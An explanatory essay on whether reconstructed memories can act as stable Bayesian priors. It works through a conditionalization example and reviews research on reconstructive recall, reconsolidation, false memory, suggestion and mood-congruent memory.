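# Can reconstructed memories serve as stable Bayesian priors for a persisting self?

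## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly people should believe things and how new evidence should change those beliefs. Its central rule is that people should start from the beliefs they already have. They retain those beliefs, and the experiences behind them, through memory, and the prevailing view among philosophers and psychologists is that remembering an event partly means reconstructing it. If recall alters what people start from, it is unclear whether their beliefs this year are still related to last year's in the way the rule requires, and in what sense one continuing person has been revising a single set of beliefs.

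### One update, worked through

Ruth went to a wedding last spring. She remembers that her friend Daniel left before the speeches, and she has wondered since whether he had quarrelled with the groom. On balance she doubts it. In October she hears that Daniel has turned down an invitation to the groom's birthday party. How much more should she now suspect a quarrel?

Bayesians express the strength of her suspicion as a credence, a number from 0 (she is certain there was no quarrel) to 1 (she is certain there was). Suppose her prior credence, the one she has before taking account of the news about the party, is 0.3. She also needs two likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. If the two men had quarrelled, Daniel would probably turn the invitation down, so suppose the likelihood is 0.8. If they had not, he might still be busy that evening, so suppose it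 is 0.2. Multiplying her prior credence in each hypothesis by the probability that Daniel declines or accepts under it gives her credence, before the news arrives, in each of the four combinations.

| | Daniel declines | Daniel accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| No quarrel | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

The rule for what she should do next is conditionalization: on learning E, the new credence in H should equal the old credence in H given E. Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, breaks it into steps that are easy to follow on the table. Ruth drops every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, which empties the right-hand column. She then scales up what remains by a common factor until it sums to 1. The left-hand column sums to 0.38, so:

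new credence in a quarrel = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The ratio of the probability of "quarrel and declines" to that of "no quarrel and declines" is 12 to 7 both before and after the news. Lin treats preserving such ratios as the essence of conditionalization, and it gives a definite meaning to the idea that one belief-state is formally related to a later one.

The arithmetic applies Bayes' theorem, which is different from the rule of conditionalization. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, explains the distinction. The theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability and connects credences that a person has at a single moment. Conditionalization is a diachronic norm, meaning that it governs how a person's beliefs at different times should fit together. Ruth could therefore do the sum correctly in October and still break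 the rule. Suppose that on hearing the news she thinks back to the wedding, and this time Daniel's exit seems abrupt, so she starts from 0.5. The same likelihoods now take her to 0.8. Her October credences are consistent with one another, so only a comparison with her September credences would reveal the change.

### What recall draws on

Ruth's memory of Daniel walking out is episodic, and her memory that Daniel and the groom were at school together is semantic. *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory* (Tooming and Miyazono, 2024) defines episodic memory as memory of past events that people represent themselves as having experienced, and semantic memory as memory of putative facts. A memory about one's own past can also be semantic. Kourken Michaelian and John Sutton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), give the example of someone who remembers having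 visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because their parents told them about it later.

A trace is whatever an experience leaves in the brain that later recall draws on. In one view, each event has its own separately stored trace. In the other, which Michaelian and Sutton describe as gradually becoming dominant, experiences all adjust the connections of a shared network, and a distinct representation of the wedding exists only when Ruth recalls it.

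Reconstruction means building a memory at recall from the trace, present cues, and background expectations, which are general knowledge of what events or things of a kind are usually like. In an example from Hemmer and Steyvers (2009), someone trying to remember their last restaurant meal may have only vague details of the visit and fill them in from knowing where they usually go. Psychologists who model recall mathematically call this general knowledge a "prior", but it differs from Ruth's prior credence. Her background expectations about how wedding guests usually behave help shape what she seems to remember, while her prior credence is her opinion about one possible quarrel.

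Recall can be reconstructive without being free invention. The philosopher Mary Salvaggio describes memory as both reconstructive and reproductive, and Michaelian and Sutton point out that moderate versions of the two views are compatible, since memories are reconstructed from stored information.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can combine these pieces into an argument with four premises.

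1. Rational updating starts from the credences a person had before the new evidence.
2. Those credences reach the present only through memory.
3. Each recall rebuilds the memory under present influences.
4. What recall rebuilds in this way is not the same prior.

Therefore Bayes' rule does not relate a person's earlier belief-states to their later ones. "Bayes' rule" here must mean conditionalization, because nobody doubts that Bayes' theorem can hold within each state.

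Premise 1 restates conditionalization. *Conditionalization* bases the rule on the idea that learning should reflect past suppositions. In September, Ruth would have given a quarrel a probability of 0.63 on the supposition that Daniel had declined such an invitation. When she learns that he has declined one, her probability for a quarrel should become 0.63. Defenders of the time-slice view reject this because they hold that what a person should believe depends only on their mental state at that moment. On their view, Ruth's September probabilities do not in themselves constrain what she should believe now.

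Matthew Frise's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with an example that is useful for premise 2. A friend asks how you know that some strange event happened, and you answer that you saw it. But having seen it in the past does not by itself explain how you know it now. Something has to connect the two, and it seems to be memory. For Ruth to respond to the news as she would have in September, memory has to preserve more than the figure 0.3. It also has to preserve her sense of how Daniel behaves when he is angry and when he is merely busy.

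Premise 3 contradicts the old view that memory stores a record of what we learn and remembering retrieves it unchanged. Frise reports that most researchers now think memory is normally constructive, and that the case is clearest for episodic memory. In boundary extension, for example, people who have seen part of a scene later remember portions that were outside their view. There is also evidence that recalling an event can change what a person recalls the next time. The premise is only that memories change, which doesn't make them wrong. Someone who remembers a little more of a street than they saw may still remember it accurately.

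The word "same" in premise 4 might refer to the number, in which case the prior survives whenever Ruth arrives at 0.3 again in October. Or it might refer to the state itself, which would have to last from September to October. An example from the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, retold by Michaelian and Sutton, shows why someone might prefer the stricter second reading. A man experiences an event, forgets it entirely, and is later implanted with a "memory" that matches the experience exactly, but only by coincidence. Martin and Deutscher deny that he remembers, because nothing connects the new state to the old experience. A sceptic can similarly say that a freshly rebuilt 0.3 matches the September credence but is a different prior. Someone could reply that conditionalization involves only numbers and the relations between them, so it can't require more than matching numbers.

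The reading of sameness we choose affects how strong a conclusion the argument supports. If sameness means having the same numerical value, and recall gives 0.3 on some days and 0.5 on others, the argument supports only the claim that the Bayesian relation is not guaranteed. To conclude that the relation never holds, the sceptic needs the stricter reading. Forgetting is a separate problem for conditionalization, since in its standard form a certainty can never be lost, but the sceptic is concerned with memories that remain and have changed.

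### What "memory as a prior" can mean

The argument also moves between several things that a person might be relying on when memory supplies a prior.

Ruth may be using a remembered event as evidence. She suspects a quarrel partly because she remembers Daniel leaving early, and her credence would be lower if she remembered him staying until midnight. In this case, she remembers something about the wedding and forms her credence by weighing it.

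She may instead have a retained credence. Between spring and October she mildly doubts that there was a quarrel, though for most of that time she is not thinking about the wedding or Daniel. Most beliefs are like this. As Frise notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the epistemology of memory, a person seems to have a vast number of beliefs at any moment and to be recollecting the content of very few. A retained credence can guide what she does without her calling anything to mind.

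Or she may remember what she used to believe: "back in September I thought a quarrel was unlikely." Ruth might correctly remember everything that happened at the wedding and still misremember what she thought of it at the time.

Pruss (2024), in *Three or four ways to implement Bayesianism*, describes two Bayesian thinkers who help to distinguish these. The first has a single book of credences and rewrites the entries with every observation. The second has a book of ur-priors, meaning starting probabilities prior to all evidence, and a growing book of observations, and works out each credence only when asked for it. The book of observations corresponds to remembered events used as evidence, and the rewritten book to retained credences. Pruss thinks that human beings, so far as they are Bayesian at all, are most like the first thinker, and suggests that they might do better to keep track of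 their past opinions, for instance in a diary. Consulting such a diary corresponds to recollecting one's former beliefs.

Reconstruction would affect these arrangements differently. If Ruth works out her credence on the spot, any change in her memory of the wedding directly affects it. If she carries a retained credence, the number can stay at 0.3 while her memory of the evening drifts, until the memory no longer supports the number. Pruss points out another limitation of the rewritten book, which the table above illustrates. Once Ruth has updated, her book holds 0.63 and 0.37, and she can't work back from those figures to the 0.06 and 0.56 that she gave to Daniel's accepting. She would have to remember her earlier opinion or have written it down.

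We have little reason to expect a single verdict to cover all of this. The philosopher Teroni examines episodic and propositional memory separately and concludes that judgements based on memory have no epistemological unity. Premise 1 of the sceptical argument is about credences, while the best evidence for premise 3 is about remembered events, so it matters how closely a credence follows the remembered event when recall reconstructs that event.

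### Two senses of "stable"

A memory can be stable in two senses. It is consistent if it comes out the same at each recall, and reliable if it is closely tied to what happened, so that Ruth would probably not have this memory if Daniel had stayed for the speeches. In Bayesian terms, a reliable apparent memory is much more probable if the event occurred than if it did not. Conditionalization by itself requires only something like consistency, since the credence Ruth starts from in October must be the one she had in September, however poor it was, but counting the remembered event as evidence requires reliability.

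After the attacks of September 11, 2001, psychologists found that memories can become consistent without becoming correct. Hirst et al. (2015) surveyed people over ten years about the attacks and about how they had learned of them. Memories of one's own circumstances on hearing dramatic public news are called flashbulb memories. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Always Remember Public Tragedy Very Accurately* illustrates how such memories settled despite disagreeing with initial reports, using a participant who said in both 2004 and 2011 that they had been ironing when they heard the news. Memories changed most in the first year. By 2011, participants were repeating more than 60 percent of the inconsistencies that had first appeared after the August 2002 survey. The researchers, quoted in PhillyVoice, described the memories that people start to settle on within a year as "stable, but not necessarily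 accurate". Participants were more likely to correct mistakes about public facts, such as the number of planes, apparently because news coverage kept supplying the answer.

That study compared people's later accounts with their own first reports, and there was no independent record of details such as who was ironing. Still, when an early and a late account conflict, at least one of them is wrong, and the people repeating the late one did not suspect an error. Their confidence stayed high throughout, as the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* also notes.

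The opposite combination occurs in the laboratory. In *That's not what you said the first time*, Stanley and Benjamin (2016) showed students 60 drawings of simple objects, then asked them to type the names of all they could remember on two or three five-minute tests. The students' answers varied from test to test. Items they listed on both of the first two tests were correct 91 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for items listed only on the first and 72 percent for items listed only on the second. Stanley and Benjamin attribute the variation to shifting cues, which make different parts of the same material accessible on different occasions.

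Eyewitness interviews about richer events show much the same thing. In *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, 21 percent of what witnesses said in a second interview was new, and 71 percent of the new information was accurate. Outright contradictions between the interviews made up less than 0.01 percent of responses. This kind of inconsistency comes mostly from recalling different details each time, unlike in the September 11 case, where people had come to tell a different story about the same morning.

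A detail that someone recalls consistently is thus more likely to be right than one they recall only sometimes. It is less clear whether people with more consistent recall are more accurate overall. Stanley and Benjamin found that people whose recall varied more were less accurate even about the items they recalled every time. The interview study found only a weak correlation between a witness's consistency and overall accuracy (r = 0.16), too small to distinguish from chance. Lists of drawings are far easier to score than accounts of a crime, which may explain why the two studies' results differ.

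A memory can also be unreliable because the original experience was mistaken. Michaelian and Sutton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on memory, use Sven Bernecker's distinction between authenticity, a memory's match with the original experience, and truth, its match with the event. Neither guarantees the other. If the man Ruth saw slipping out before the speeches was someone else in a similar suit, she could remember exactly what she saw, the same way every time, and still be wrong about Daniel.

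## What changes when a memory is recalled

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument holds that each recall rebuilds a memory under present influences. Suppose that Ruth, thinking back in October, now remembers Daniel's exit from the wedding as abrupt. On the mildest reading of the premise, the construction claim, she has combined what she kept from the spring with other material, such as her idea of how an offended guest behaves. The carry-over claim adds that, having remembered an abrupt exit in October, she is more likely to remember one in December. The strongest reading, the replacement claim, is that the October version has replaced the trace from the spring, so she has nothing older to return to.

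How safely someone can rely on memory for a prior credence depends on which of these claims are true. If only the construction claim is true, a distortion can disappear along with the cue that prompted it. If errors carry over, they can build up from one recall to the next. If each recall replaces the trace, the earlier version can't be recovered, even with a better cue or in a quieter moment.

### Recall combines several sources

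*The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations* (Rugg and Renoult, 2025) reviews what happens in the brain when a cue brings back an event. While Ruth watches Daniel leave, what she sees and how she interprets it produce a pattern of activity across her cortex. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores a record of that pattern. Later, a cue that overlaps with part of the pattern can lead the hippocampus to reactivate more of it, which supplies some of what she remembers. The cue and the returning details also call up general knowledge, which supplies the rest. Her brain can then encode the resulting memory afresh, as it would any other experience.

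The mixing is clearest when general knowledge and the event point to different answers. Cheng (2024), in *Distinct mechanisms and functions of episodic memory*, gives the example of someone who remembers seeing a toaster in a friend's kitchen. They may have seen it there, or they may have seen it in the bathroom and remember the kitchen because they expect toasters to be in kitchens. In an experiment Cheng describes, Zöllner and colleagues put objects in rooms where they don't belong. A participant who later named the actual room was probably remembering the event, while one who named the usual room was probably relying on general knowledge. Participants named the usual room more often for objects that had played no part in their task. Ruth had no particular reason in the spring to notice how Daniel left, so this is the sort of detail her background expectations might fill in.

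Memory for when things happened shows a similar mixture. In *Role of sparse episodic information in the progressive construction of event time*, Procida, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 40-minute episode of the television series *24*, then had them place 80 two-second clips on a timeline of it. The viewers did this very precisely. People who had not seen the episode did much worse and did not improve when they repeated the task, but another group improved after watching extra fragments in chronological order between attempts. In an earlier experiment by the same group of researchers, viewers who had not been shown the end of the episode placed clips too early, as if to leave room for a conventional ending. The viewers had evidently fitted what they saw to a template of how stories go, but most of their precision came from having watched the episode.

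Some researchers also defend the construction claim with brain imaging. Remembering the past and imagining the future engage much the same network of regions, which suggests that both depend on a shared process of building scenes. Rugg and Renoult doubt this inference because retrieving general facts engages essentially the same network. The overlap may mean only that all three activities draw heavily on conceptual knowledge. They accept that recall combines information from different sources, but they count the result as a memory only if it would not exist without the person's experience of the event. They also expect general knowledge to contribute more when an event is remote and its trace has degraded.

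### Errors that carry over

The classic evidence that a person's memory changes from one telling to the next comes from Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist. In work published in 1932, he had English readers study "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale with many details that were strange to them. Each reader then reproduced the story several times, first after about fifteen minutes and later at much longer intervals. *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition* (Nadel, Campbell and Ryan, 2007) summarizes Bartlett's finding that the story typically became shorter and more stereotyped, as readers dropped some details, transformed others and added new ones.

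We can't tell from Bartlett's method how much of this the retelling caused. A reader producing a fourth version had already recalled the story three times, but had also had longer to forget it. Bartlett would have needed a comparison group who waited just as long and recalled the story only once.

Bridge and Paller (2012), in *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion*, came closer to separating the two. On the first day, twelve people learned where each of 180 pictured objects belonged on a computer screen. They practised until they had placed each object within 3.9 cm of the right spot twice in a row. On the second day, they placed 120 of the objects from memory, without feedback. On the third day, they placed all 180.

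For the 120 objects, the third-day placements were on average 4.92 cm from the correct location but only 3.59 cm from where the same person had put the object the day before. People placed 69 percent of these objects closer to their previous answer than to the correct location. This pull toward the previous answer does not seem to have been limited to locations they had already forgotten by the second day, since the second-day errors were about the same size for objects that showed it (4.68 cm) and objects that did not (4.90 cm).

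Alternatively, a remembered location might have drifted overnight, before the second-day test, and then stayed put. The answers on the second and third days would then agree even if the second-day test had no effect. Bridge and Paller acknowledge that they can't rule out earlier drift, with people rehearsing the wrong spot during the test. However, their recordings of electrical activity at the scalp suggest that something relevant happened during the test. Activity between 700 and 1,000 milliseconds after an object appeared was stronger when the person later repeated that day's answer closely, but it did not predict how accurate they would be.

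The firmest evidence of carry-over in this experiment is that participants placed objects more accurately on the third day if they had also placed them on the second. Bridge and Paller had matched the two sets of objects for accuracy beforehand, so the second-day test must have made the difference. This benefit is compatible with the pull towards earlier errors, because recalling a location seems to have kept the memory of it roughly as it was that day, including any error it had already picked up. Average error grew by more than a centimetre between the first and second days and by much less between the second and third.

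The September 11 accounts stabilized in a similar way over a much longer period. Hirst and colleagues checked whether six features of each person's account, such as where they were and who they first spoke to, matched their answers in the first survey. Among the 202 people who completed all four surveys, 63 percent of answers matched after 11 months. The figure fell another 7 percentage points by 35 months, then did not change significantly over the next seven years.

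One participant first reported that she was sitting in her office when she heard the news. A year later she said she was standing on the street, and her later accounts also placed her outside. Hirst and colleagues suggest that she may have been in both places that day and attached the wrong one to the moment she heard. An error like this starts from something that really happened, which may help explain why it is so easy to keep repeating.

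It is harder to say whether retelling caused the accounts to settle. People who had talked more about the attacks were neither more nor less consistent than others. This is some evidence against a large effect of retelling, though the survey asked how much they had discussed the attacks, not how often they had told their own story. A film could correct mistakes about public facts, as news coverage did, but no film would correct a mistake about where Ruth's friends were standing at a wedding. After *Fahrenheit 9/11* showed where President Bush had been that morning, the proportion of its viewers who answered a question about this correctly rose from 59 to 90 percent, and it was still 87 percent seven years later.

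An earlier report on the same project, *Long-Term Memory for the Terrorist Attack of September 11* (Cuc, Hirst and colleagues, 2009), found that people remembered their own emotional reactions less well than where they had been or who had told them the news.

### What recall preserves

Repeated recall can make people's accounts of an event more detailed and consistent, whereas the accounts should get steadily worse if recall mainly distorted memories. Nadel and colleagues asked twelve people aged 40 to 63 to describe events from their own lives that were at least two years old, and returned to twelve of each person's memories five times over four weeks. The accounts grew longer and more detailed over the first three sessions and then levelled off. They also became more consistent, with people repeating a larger share of the details from one session to the next.

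Nadel's study used a very different task from Bartlett's, which may explain why their results look opposite. Bartlett's readers were trying to remember an unfamiliar story, while Nadel's participants recalled especially memorable episodes they had chosen from their own lives. Each time, the interviewers asked them for everything they could remember, including details they had already given. The growth in detail was also less clear-cut when the researchers averaged the results for each person instead of counting every memory separately.

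Nobody checked whether the extra details were true. Remarks such as "I think this was..." became less common after the first session, though there were few to begin with. A person who has told a story several times may therefore sound surer of it without having learned anything new about the event. If Ruth treats that added confidence as further evidence about Daniel, she is counting the same memory more than once.

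Repetition has clearer benefits when researchers know what people were trying to remember. Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, ran three experiments with 232 people, who listened to two very short stories and recalled them over periods of up to a month. In one story, a father and son ride downhill on a bicycle, the brakes fail and they hit a tree. Those events are part of the gist, while the boy's position on the handlebars is a peripheral detail. Participants remembered the gist better and forgot the peripheral details faster, whether or not they had recalled the stories in the meantime. Earlier recall helped them remember both.

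In *Neural mechanisms of reactivation-induced updating that enhance and distort memory*, St Jacques, Olm and Schacter (2013) studied people's memories of a museum tour they had taken. According to the researchers, reactivating a memory helps to stabilize it but can also distort it if new information gets in. The next section covers how suggestion introduces such information.

Memories of ordinary events might still contain many errors that nobody is in a position to notice. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) tested this in *The Truth Is Out There* with two real events whose details they could verify. One was a mask-fitting procedure that a hospital required of its employees, and the other was an audio-guided art tour that the researchers designed (Diamond, *How accurate is our memory?*, TheScienceBreaker). Two days to two years later, younger and older adults described these events in as much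 detail as they could. The researchers then broke each account into separate details and compared every verifiable one with what had happened.

Between 93 and 95 percent of the details people recalled were accurate, and this held across ages and delays. Memory scientists and other academics surveyed had expected much lower accuracy. The Association for Psychological Science reports that even at best, people recalled only about a quarter of the experience. But they mostly left out what they had forgotten, and there was little sign that they had invented details to replace it.

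These people were recalling under favourable conditions. Diamond points out that they had received no misinformation or leading questions and had no other events that they could easily confuse with the one they were recalling. They could also choose what to mention and how precisely to describe it, whereas Bridge and Paller's participants had to pick an exact spot for every object, however unsure they were. Someone who put an object 4 cm from its proper place might still have been right to say that it belonged in the upper left of the screen. So the fine detail of a memory can become distorted while the rougher statements that people base on it remain true.

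Ruth remembers that Daniel left before the speeches and that he left abruptly. The first memory is part of the gist of the evening, which people tend to get right when they mention it unprompted. The second is a detail about how he left, and she came up with it only after hearing news that gave her a reason to look for it. It is probably less reliable, though it would be more useful for judging whether there had been a quarrel.

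### Whether the original trace survives

Research on reconsolidation strengthened the idea that recall might replace a memory trace. A new memory takes time to become stable, a process known as consolidation. According to the reconsolidation hypothesis, recalling a stable memory can make its trace changeable again, and the brain then has to stabilize it a second time. If new information arrives in the meantime, or something interferes with the second stabilization, the trace may change.

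The best-known experiment is by Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), who taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. Later they played the tone again as a reminder and injected the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, with a drug that blocks the making of new proteins. When next tested, the rats showed much less fear of the tone. Rats that received the drug without the reminder remained afraid. The reminder therefore seemed to make an established memory need new proteins to persist.

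This doesn't establish the replacement claim, even for rats. The drug might have made the memory inaccessible without destroying it, a possibility Bridge and Paller mention in discussing reconsolidation. And even if an injection after recall can disrupt a memory trace, ordinary recall might leave it intact.

Researchers studying people usually use new learning instead of drugs. In an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues (2007), which Rugg and Renoult describe, participants studied one list of items and later a second. Just before the second list, the researchers reminded some of them of the first. When later recalling the first list, these participants included more items from the second than the others did. Hupbach and colleagues concluded that the reminder had reactivated the memory of the first list and allowed new items to enter it.

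Sederberg and colleagues (2011) explained the same result without any change to the original memory. In their account, the reminder brings back the setting in which people learned the first list, and they then study the second list with that setting in mind, so both lists become linked to it. When people later use the setting to recall the first list, they also recall items from the second. These intrusions would appear under either explanation, so they aren't evidence that the first memory changed.

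Attempts to replicate prominent human studies have also failed. Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) re-examined a well-known finding that people perform a learned sequence of finger taps less well if they recall it just before learning another. They failed to reproduce the effect in four attempts with 64 participants in total. In three further experiments, they used sequences resembling phone numbers or passwords, and recall appeared to protect the original sequence. Chalkia and colleagues (2020) tried to replicate a prominent method for weakening fear, in which people are reminded of a frightening association shortly before learning that it no longer holds, but found no lasting reduction in fear. These failures make it hard to believe that a memory trace is rewritten every time someone recalls it, though human memories may still reconsolidate under narrow conditions.

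There is also more direct evidence that older and newer versions of a memory can coexist. In an imaging study by Kuhl and colleagues (2012), people learned to associate a word with one picture, such as a face, and later with another, such as an object. Even when they correctly retrieved the newer picture, their brain activity showed signs of the older one, and they responded more slowly when those signs were stronger. *Solidity Meets Surprise* (Siestrup, 2023) reports behavioural results suggesting that people who see an altered version of a remembered episode add it as a variant rather than overwrite the original. *Memory updating and the structure of event representations* (Wahlheim and Zacks, 2025) describes how someone can store the new features of a changed event together with the outdated memory and the relationship between them. Ruth could then know that she used to picture a quiet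 exit and now pictures an abrupt one.

Rugg and Renoult conclude from findings like these that it is unclear whether "memory updating" exists, if the term means that recall changes the content of the original trace. A newer trace may instead outcompete the original at recall. They cite a 2025 experiment in which reminders led rodents to form a new group of memory cells in the hippocampus that had little or no overlap with the original group. They think researchers still can't say when recall creates a new trace and when it strengthens or modifies an old one.

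Even if recall doesn't destroy the original trace, the trace may not last. Rugg and Renoult discuss the view that a hippocampal trace gradually degrades and becomes inaccessible if it isn't reactivated. Someone might then remember a distant event only through a chain of re-encodings, each based on the last recall and able to introduce errors. Rugg and Renoult allow that such a memory still comes from the event, but add that enough modification along the way could break the connection.

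The physical trace of a memory appears to change even without recall. Most excitatory connections between neurons in the hippocampus sit on tiny protrusions called spines, and one estimate for mice is that all of these spines are replaced within three to six weeks. A group of neurons can apparently continue to encode a memory while its connections, and even the particular neurons involved, change. If a sceptic requires the trace to stay physically the same, memories that have never been recalled would fail that requirement too.

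The construction and carry-over claims are both well supported, though what carries over is often an improvement. The replacement claim is not supported as a general account of human recall. Premise 3 is therefore true in the sense that present influences help shape what Ruth remembers, but this doesn't entitle the sceptic to assume that her memory from the spring is gone. Her difficulty is telling which version she has recalled. Ten years after September 11, people's confidence in their memories was almost unrelated to how well those memories matched their first reports (r = 0.07).

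## How priming, suggestion and mood alter recall

Ruth began to remember Daniel's exit as abrupt only after hearing that he had turned down an invitation. The news could have changed the memory itself, turning an ordinary exit into an abrupt one. Or it could have changed which memories came to mind, so that she thought of the exit and not of the hour Daniel had spent laughing with the groom beforehand. In the second case, her picture of the evening would be misleading even though everything she remembered might be accurate. Psychologists have produced both kinds of change by priming people with related material, making suggestions to them and altering their mood.

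### Words that were not on the list

In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, people study a list of words such as "bed", "tired" and "wake", all associated with a word that isn't on the list, in this case "sleep". When Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived James Deese's task in 1995, their participants recalled the missing word 40 percent of the time in one experiment and 55 percent in another. *Encoding strategy affects false recall and recognition* notes that this was about as often as they recalled words from the middle of the lists. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* traces the effect to a much older report by Kirkpatrick, whose students heard words such as "thimble" and "knife" and then listed "needle" and "fork" as well.

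*Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* describes two steps that can produce a false memory. When people study a list of words related to "sleep", each word slightly activates "sleep" through priming, even though it isn't on the list. At the test, "sleep" then comes to mind easily, and people fail to recognize that they only thought of it. Because the priming happens during study, a memory can start to go wrong before anyone recalls it.

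According to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, four or five related words are enough to produce the DRM illusion, and it can last for weeks or months. People are highly confident in what they falsely remember. Warning them in advance makes the error less common but doesn't get rid of it.

Seeming to remember "sleep" is therefore weak evidence that it was on the list. To work out how weak, we would need to know how often people recall "sleep" when it is on the list, which is presumably more often. The figures above only compare "sleep" with other words. The lists are also designed to produce this error. Diamond's participants, who described real events in their own words, invented very little. Ruth is probably most at risk where several things she noticed fit one theme. If she saw Daniel frown and the groom turn away, she might come to remember raised voices too.

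### Suggested details and suggested events

The wording of a question can introduce a false detail into recall. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students estimated just over 40 miles per hour on average when the question used "smashed into", and about 32 when it used "contacted". In a second experiment with 150 students, they asked a week later whether there had been any broken glass. There had been none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of 50 who had not been asked about speed.

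The verb may have changed how some students remembered the crash, or it may have influenced the guesses of those who were unsure. Most of the "smashed" group still gave the right answer.

The misinformation effect occurs when misleading information after an event makes people's memory reports less accurate. *Memory in and about Affect* (Eich, Geraerts et al., 2008) describes an experiment in which Forgas and colleagues showed people pictures of a car crash and a wedding party. An hour later, the researchers put people in a happy, neutral or sad mood by having them relive an event from their own lives. Everyone then answered a questionnaire, which for some people contained false details about the pictures. Those who had read the false details later accepted more of them as real. The effect was largest in happy people and almost disappeared in sad ones. One explanation is that happy people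 rely more on what they already know about such scenes, while sad people attend more closely to the details in front of them.

*False memories in forensic psychology* stresses how different it is to make someone believe they experienced an entire event. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* describes the design of the best-known attempt, Loftus and Pickrell's 1995 "lost in the mall" study. Each of 24 students received a booklet of four stories from their childhood, three supplied by a relative and one made up by the researchers. In the made-up story, the student got lost in a shopping mall at about age five and an elderly woman found them crying. The students wrote down what they remembered and then discussed the stories in two interviews. Six of them, or 25 percent, reported a full or partial memory of being lost.

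The proportion of people found to have a "false memory" depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people, after excluding 63 others whose relatives thought they might really have got lost. They coded 15 percent as having a false memory when participants filled in the booklet, 19 percent at the first interview and 35 percent at the second. They also asked participants directly whether they remembered the event and, if not, whether they believed it had happened. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin later reanalysed the transcripts and reached a far lower figure.

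| Measure | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Researchers coded a full memory | 8% |
| Researchers coded a partial memory | 27% |
| Participant said they remembered the event | 14% |
| Participant did not remember the event but believed it had happened | 52% |
| Andrews and Brewin's estimate of false memories | 4% |

Andrews and Brewin looked for six core details of the story in the transcripts that the researchers had coded as false memories. On average, people explicitly recalled fewer than two. Of those with supposedly partial memories, 58 percent did not recall being lost, compared with 20 percent of those with supposedly full ones. Andrews and Brewin also thought that half of the reports might describe real events. *Still Lost in the Mall* rejects their conclusion because memory is reconstructive. If people build memories out of whatever they have available, a false memory of getting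 lost should be patchy and include bits of real shopping trips.

It seems odd, though, to count someone as remembering that they got lost when they recall only the shop. Murphy and colleagues required some element of memory, "however minor", to code a report as a partial memory, and two independent coders agreed only moderately well on how to classify the reports (kappa = 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 14 percent who said that they remembered is probably the most useful figure here, since people reason from what they take themselves to remember. Even these people might have noticed something wrong. When the researchers revealed that one of the four stories was fake, 85 percent of all participants identified it correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Participants coded as having a false memory had also rated it much less clear than their true ones (3.2 out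 of 10, against 6.1).

The 52 percent who believed without remembering may have made no mistake in reasoning. A researcher had told them that an older relative reported the event, and most people would be right to trust such a report. Some may already have thought they had probably got lost at some point. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* points out that implantation studies do not systematically measure what people believed beforehand.

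The people who gained a memory may also count the suggestion twice. Suppose Ruth's cousin tells her that Daniel slammed the door on his way out, and Ruth thinks this report is three times as likely with a quarrel as without one. Her credence in a quarrel should rise from 0.3 to about 0.56. A month later she seems to remember the slam herself, but only because of what her cousin said. If she treats this apparent memory as separate evidence of the same strength, her credence rises again, to about 0.79. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but she wrongly assumed that the memory was independent of the report.

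### Mood and what comes to mind

The main evidence about mood concerns which memories people recall. Gordon Bower's *Mood and memory* (1981) describes experiments in which people under hypnosis entered a happy or sad mood, then recalled experiences from their childhood or a daily diary. They recalled a greater percentage of the experiences that matched their mood. Bower explained this with a network that links each emotion to the events, ideas and bodily reactions that go with it. In this network, sadness activates whatever it is linked to, much as "bed" activates "sleep", making sad events easier to recall.

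In this effect, mood-congruent memory, a sad person more readily recalls sad things. It is easy to confuse with mood-dependent memory, in which a sad person more readily recalls whatever they learned while sad, including the pleasant parts. Bower's network predicts both effects, but the mood-dependent one has proved much less reliable. In an early experiment, Bower and colleagues had people learn one list of words while happy and another while sad. Participants later recalled 70 percent of the words when they were in the same mood as when they learned the list, and 46 percent when they weren't.

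Bower and Mayer (1985), in *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval*, tested the effect again with 48 people. Those in a matching mood recalled 49 percent of the first list, and those in the opposite mood recalled 53 percent. For the second list, the figures were 67 and 58 percent. There was no reliable difference on this or most other measures, and Bower and Mayer, one of whom had been a leading proponent of the idea, called mood-dependent retrieval "evanescent". Across studies published between 1975 and 1985, the strongest mood-dependent effects came from studies that asked about real-life events and from those with small samples, where large effects are more likely to arise by chance.

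Mood-congruent memory has held up better. Mayer and McCormick, in *Mood-congruent recall and natural mood*, found it in three studies of 614 people in their ordinary moods, which makes it harder to dismiss as a side effect of hypnosis or depression. *A meta-analytic review of mood-congruent implicit memory in depressed mood* (2014) covers 20 studies and finds that depressed groups also favour negative material in tasks that test memory without deliberate recall.

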